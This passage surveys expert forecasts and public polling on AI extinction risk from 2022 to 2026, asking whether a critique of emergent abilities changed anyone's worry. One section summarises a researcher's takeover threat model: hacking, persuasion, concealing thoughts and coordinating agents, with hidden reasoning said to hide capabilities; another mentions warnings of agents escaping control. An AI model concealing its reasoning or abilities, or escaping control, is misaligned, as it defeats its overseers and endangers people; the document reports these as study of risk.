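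One respondent criticized the passage for extrapolating "naively from a graph". This person didn't consider a smooth trend a reason to be afraid, so learning that abilities improve smoothly wouldn't have alarmed or reassured them. Andrew Ng found smooth trends comforting and Dario Amodei finds them worrying, so it is hard to say whether the critique should have made the average expert more or less worried.

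The choice of whom to survey can easily affect the average estimate more than any argument does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard a question adapted from the AI Impacts surveys. Before the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who come to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the difference doesn't show that opinion rose by 34 points. The organizers also surveyed the same people after the event, which is the right way to measure what it changed.

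### Forecasters since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has also collected estimates both before and after the critique. It asks AI experts and superforecasters, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines as people who finished in the top 2 percent in a large government-sponsored forecasting tournament or did very well on a public forecasting site.

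The institute's researchers ran their first tournament on threats to humanity in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 3 percent. That single figure doesn't show the tournament's main finding, that the experts and the superforecasters disagreed widely.

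In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. It began too late to show whether individual experts changed their minds around the time of the critique, but it does show how slowly their views change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares panelists' forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those the same people made in April and May 2026. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first forecast.

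Most of the panelists barely changed their forecasts over those nine months, despite large advances in AI. A technical dispute about metrics would probably have changed their forecasts even less. But the scale measures AI's importance, not its danger, so an expert could become more worried without changing the forecast.

The panel estimated the danger between 19 May and 10 June 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panelists gave the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. They did this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were:

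| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Speed matters a great deal to the experts in these answers. Both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is the main point of the argument from fast steady progress. They disagreed partly about warning. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before AI could kill so many people. This resembles the question of whether people would see a dangerous ability coming, but with disasters as the warning instead of test scores.

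The 2022 figure of 3 percent can't be compared with the 2026 figures to find a trend, because it covers only extinction, while the 2026 figures also include disasters that kill 10 percent of humanity. Even if opinion hadn't changed, the later figures should be higher.

Other studies counted much smaller disasters as catastrophes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to one within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives its own experts' estimate as 0.3 percent by 2030, but that panel was considering the deaths of more than 800 million people.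 Because the two studies asked about such different outcomes, their estimates don't show that one group was over 30 times as worried as the other.

### Why did individuals change their minds?

People who explain why they changed their minds can say whether benchmark jumps had anything to do with it, which these surveys can't show. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023, three days after the critique came out, that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did.

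In interviews that month, Hinton said that digital systems might have a better way of learning than brains do. Many copies of the same model can learn different things and share what they learn almost instantly, while people have to teach each other slowly. He was also impressed by how much knowledge the latest models contained. This argument is about how the technology works, and it would be just as strong if every benchmark score had risen steadily.

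Bengio's stated reason was general surprise. In his Senate testimony, he described gains that he and many others had not expected. Neither of them persuaded Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same award. Although all of these researchers could see the same models and graphs, their estimates differed widely. Field reports that LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent.

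Wei and Schaeffer both refined their positions on measurement and prediction during the dispute over sudden jumps in ability. Those changes didn't concern danger, so they don't show whether either researcher became more or less afraid of AI.

By late 2026, several prominent researchers were giving much higher estimates than the surveys' medians. One was Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. His TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026), put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He wrote that he was pointing out that some of the most basic debates about AI safety remain unresolved, not claiming precision. Tom Reed, writing up an interview with him, reports that Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three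 years.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act for it
- concealing its thoughts, which he says is increasingly common in the newest models
- planning and coordination among many AI agents

Irving argues that these skills are very close to the ones companies train for on purpose. If so, the danger doesn't depend on an ability appearing unexpectedly. The essay resembles the argument from fast, steady progress, and the mirage critique hardly affects it. Concealment is a partial exception and a reason to worry about hidden abilities, since a model that hides its thoughts may also hide what it can do.

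EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. At a summit in New Delhi that October, Turner gave a one in three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years and called for slowing the largest training runs to give safety researchers more time. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei as estimating a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

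These figures don't show that experts in general became more worried between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, one in ten of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues already gave at least a 25 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and journalists are more likely to report an estimate of 50 percent than one of 2 percent. Irving also doubts that experts will settle their main disagreements before it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause in AI development now.

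## Did public worry change?

American public opinion changed more than expert opinion did. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 percent, and it has stayed near that level since. The mirage critique came out in the middle of that period and didn't reverse the rise. The narrower fear that AI will end the human race eased in 2024 and returned in 2025. No pollster seems to have asked the public about emergent abilities, and few people probably heard enough about the dispute to react to it.

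### Two questions that pollsters repeated

Few polls on AI go back far enough to show a trend (Our World in Data, 2026). One of the best American series appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 question included a short definition of AI that Pew later dropped. Pew recruits its panel at random, and the 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

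The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", a question closer to the debate over AI risk. Its respondents signed up to take surveys, so its samples are less reliable than random ones. The series also has no result from before the pause letter. When YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned.

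The YouGov column below adds those two answers together:

| Date | Event in the dispute | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | 37% | |
| December 2022 | | 38% | |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | | |
| 3 April 2023 | | | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | | | 46% |
| 16 April 2023 | *60 Minutes* broadcast | | |
| 28 April 2023 | Mirage critique | | |
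| 8 May 2023 | Stanford HAI's article on the critique | | |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | 52% | |
| 20 November 2023 | | | 43% |
| February 2024 | Quanta's second article | | |
| August 2024 | University of Bath's "no existential threat" release | 51% | |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| June 2025 | | 50% | 43% |
| June 2026 | | 52% | |

### Did worry fall after the critique?

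The whole rise in Pew's series came between the December and August surveys, and too much happened in those seven and a half months to attribute it to any one event. GPT-4, the pause letter, Senator Murphy's post, the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the critique and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google all came within seven weeks. ChatGPT had been out for only two weeks by the December survey, when concern was just one point higher than a year earlier. The critique may have kept the August figure from being higher, but it didn't bring concern back to its old level.

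YouGov's second April poll ended five days before *60 Minutes* aired its story about a program that had supposedly taught itself Bengali. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, 43 percent were concerned, 3 points fewer than in that April poll. That drop is barely larger than chance would produce with samples of these sizes. The broadcast and the critique both came between these polls, so their effects may have canceled out, or neither may have had much effect. The April figures may also have been unusually high because the pause letter was still in the news.

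YouGov's poll of late 2024 showed a larger fall, with only 36 percent concerned, according to MarketingProfs. Less than four months earlier, the University of Bath had announced that language models pose no existential threat. This is the only large drop in either series that follows reassuring coverage, and Bath's message directly addressed the fear YouGov asked about.

But Americans were also becoming more positive about AI in general. In surveys by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. A claim about extinction can't easily explain a change in such a broad judgment, but two years of using chatbots without a disaster could explain both declines. Fear of extinction also rose again, from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025), although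 Bath had not withdrawn its claim.

The British figures do include results from well before the dispute. YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5 percent in 2016 to 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in mid-2023, soon after the critique came out. No other cause gained support between the last two surveys. Yet Britons did not become more likely to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

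### Opinion in late 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers people could choose. When Pew offered a middle option, 37 percent chose it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University offered no middle option when it asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55 percent chose harm while 34 percent chose good.

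*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Sixty-four percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone can hold both views whether AI's abilities emerge suddenly or gradually.

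The highest figure for fear of extinction is 73 percent, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In that poll, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Earlier that month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

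It would be a mistake to put Quinnipiac's 73 percent at the end of YouGov's series and conclude that fear had nearly doubled since March 2025. The questions are too different. YouGov has also asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked how likely extinction was:

| Poll | What people were asked about | Share |
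|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI "will cause" the end of the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will cause it | 41% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The same person could give a worried answer to Quinnipiac and a calm one to Jain without contradiction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent doesn't think it's likely, but may well be concerned that AI could threaten human survival, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it seems.

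The order of the questions might also have mattered, since YouGov's first poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. YouGov checked this in its second April poll by moving that question to the end and asking about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. The total for AI was still 46 percent, which ranked fifth, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66 percent each.

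In the second poll, only 43 percent of respondents were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. This is illogical, because AI is one of the possible causes. Naming a particular threat apparently makes people more worried about it, so some of the measured worry comes from the question.

The Pew and YouGov questions don't measure the same worry either. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. That August, Pew found nearly the opposite pattern when it asked about the growing use of AI in daily life: 42 percent of the younger group and 61 percent of the older group were more concerned than excited. Many older people evidently dislike having more AI in daily life but don't expect it to end humanity.

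### Could the public have reacted to the dispute?

The critique could have reduced public worry only if many people heard about it and were worried partly because of sudden jumps in model abilities. Suppose 5 percent of adults read about the critique, and one in ten of them stopped worrying because of it. National concern would fall by half a percentage point, too little for Pew's survey to detect. At that rate, a fall of 3 points would require 30 percent of adults to read about it, an implausibly large audience for a technical paper about how language models are scored.

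People who follow AI closely are the most likely to have come across the critique. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all adults. Even if the critique reassured this group, they were still more worried than average. However, people often overestimate their own knowledge, and a poll can't show how worried they would have been without the critique. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, found that public awareness of AI was rising but still uneven.

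Most people's worries also have little to do with sudden jumps in AI abilities. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. In Britain in 2023, 52 percent said AI made them think first of everyday matters such as jobs, and only 17 percent said they thought first of an apocalypse.

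Even people who expect AI to cause extinction may not think about it much. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but most of them, 25 percent of all voters, didn't rank AI among their top two issues. Roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked it that high, about the same as the 5 or 6 percent of other voters who did. A belief that affects people's priorities so little probably doesn't rest on a close reading of the evidence, so correcting that evidence may not change it.

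### Experiments with risk messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits, then measured participants' concerns.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

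These results suggest that coverage like the *60 Minutes* report could have frightened viewers, at least briefly. They also make it plausible that a headline such as "no existential threat" could reassure people. But if fears about extinction and fears about present harms are largely separate, rebutting an argument about extinction would probably leave most fears about present harms intact. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so its results might barely change even if the rebuttal convinced everyone.

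Hoes and Gilardi didn't test a rebuttal. Researchers could do so by having only some participants read the critique, and the same kind of experiment would work for experts.

Advocates have looked for messages that move people to act as well as worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public mobilization. It attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to "exponential growth bias", the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. It recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction.

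That bias makes the argument from fast, steady progress less persuasive. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks in seven months. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour every seven months will predict seven-hour tasks after three and a half years. If the length keeps doubling, AI will be doing 64-hour tasks by then. People can follow a story about a model that suddenly learns Persian without doing any such calculation, which may help explain why Tristan Harris was still telling it in 2026.

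### What else could explain the trend?

Personal experience with AI doesn't explain the 2023 rise in concern very well. Young people use chatbots more, so their opinions would have changed most if experience were the cause. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 points among those 65 and older. The rise was similar in every age group, which better fits a shared cause, such as the heavy news coverage of AI that spring.

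Use has grown a great deal since then. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of adults used chatbots and 24 percent used them daily. The effect of use on worry seems to depend on the question asked. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51 percent of weekly users expected AI to be good for society and 27 percent expected it to be bad. YouGov (2026) found that most people who had never used AI expected bad effects. Yet in April 2023, 63 percent of frequent users feared that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. Some of that gap probably comes from age, since younger people were more likely to use AI and more afraid of extinction.

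Fear for jobs is a better explanation of recent changes, but only for some people. In the surveys of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Pew's total for concern has been flat since 2023, but this hides large movements in opposite directions:

| Age group | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
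|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and older | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Among adults under 30, concern about AI and pessimism about jobs both rose, but among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 9 points even as slightly more of them expected job losses. Worry about jobs doesn't explain the return of extinction fears in 2025 either, since YouGov found that 35 percent of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI in June 2025, the same share as in July 2023.

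Worry about AI now depends more on politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and had the same access to the critique, so neither the advances nor the critique can explain the split without some reason why liberals reacted differently. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is one likely reason. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

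Incidents and warnings from the industry probably contributed too. Quinnipiac took its September poll after warnings about AI agents escaping human control, but a single result of 73 percent can't show whether those warnings raised the number. Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share choosing harm barely changed, going from 55 to 53 percent despite six months of alarming news.
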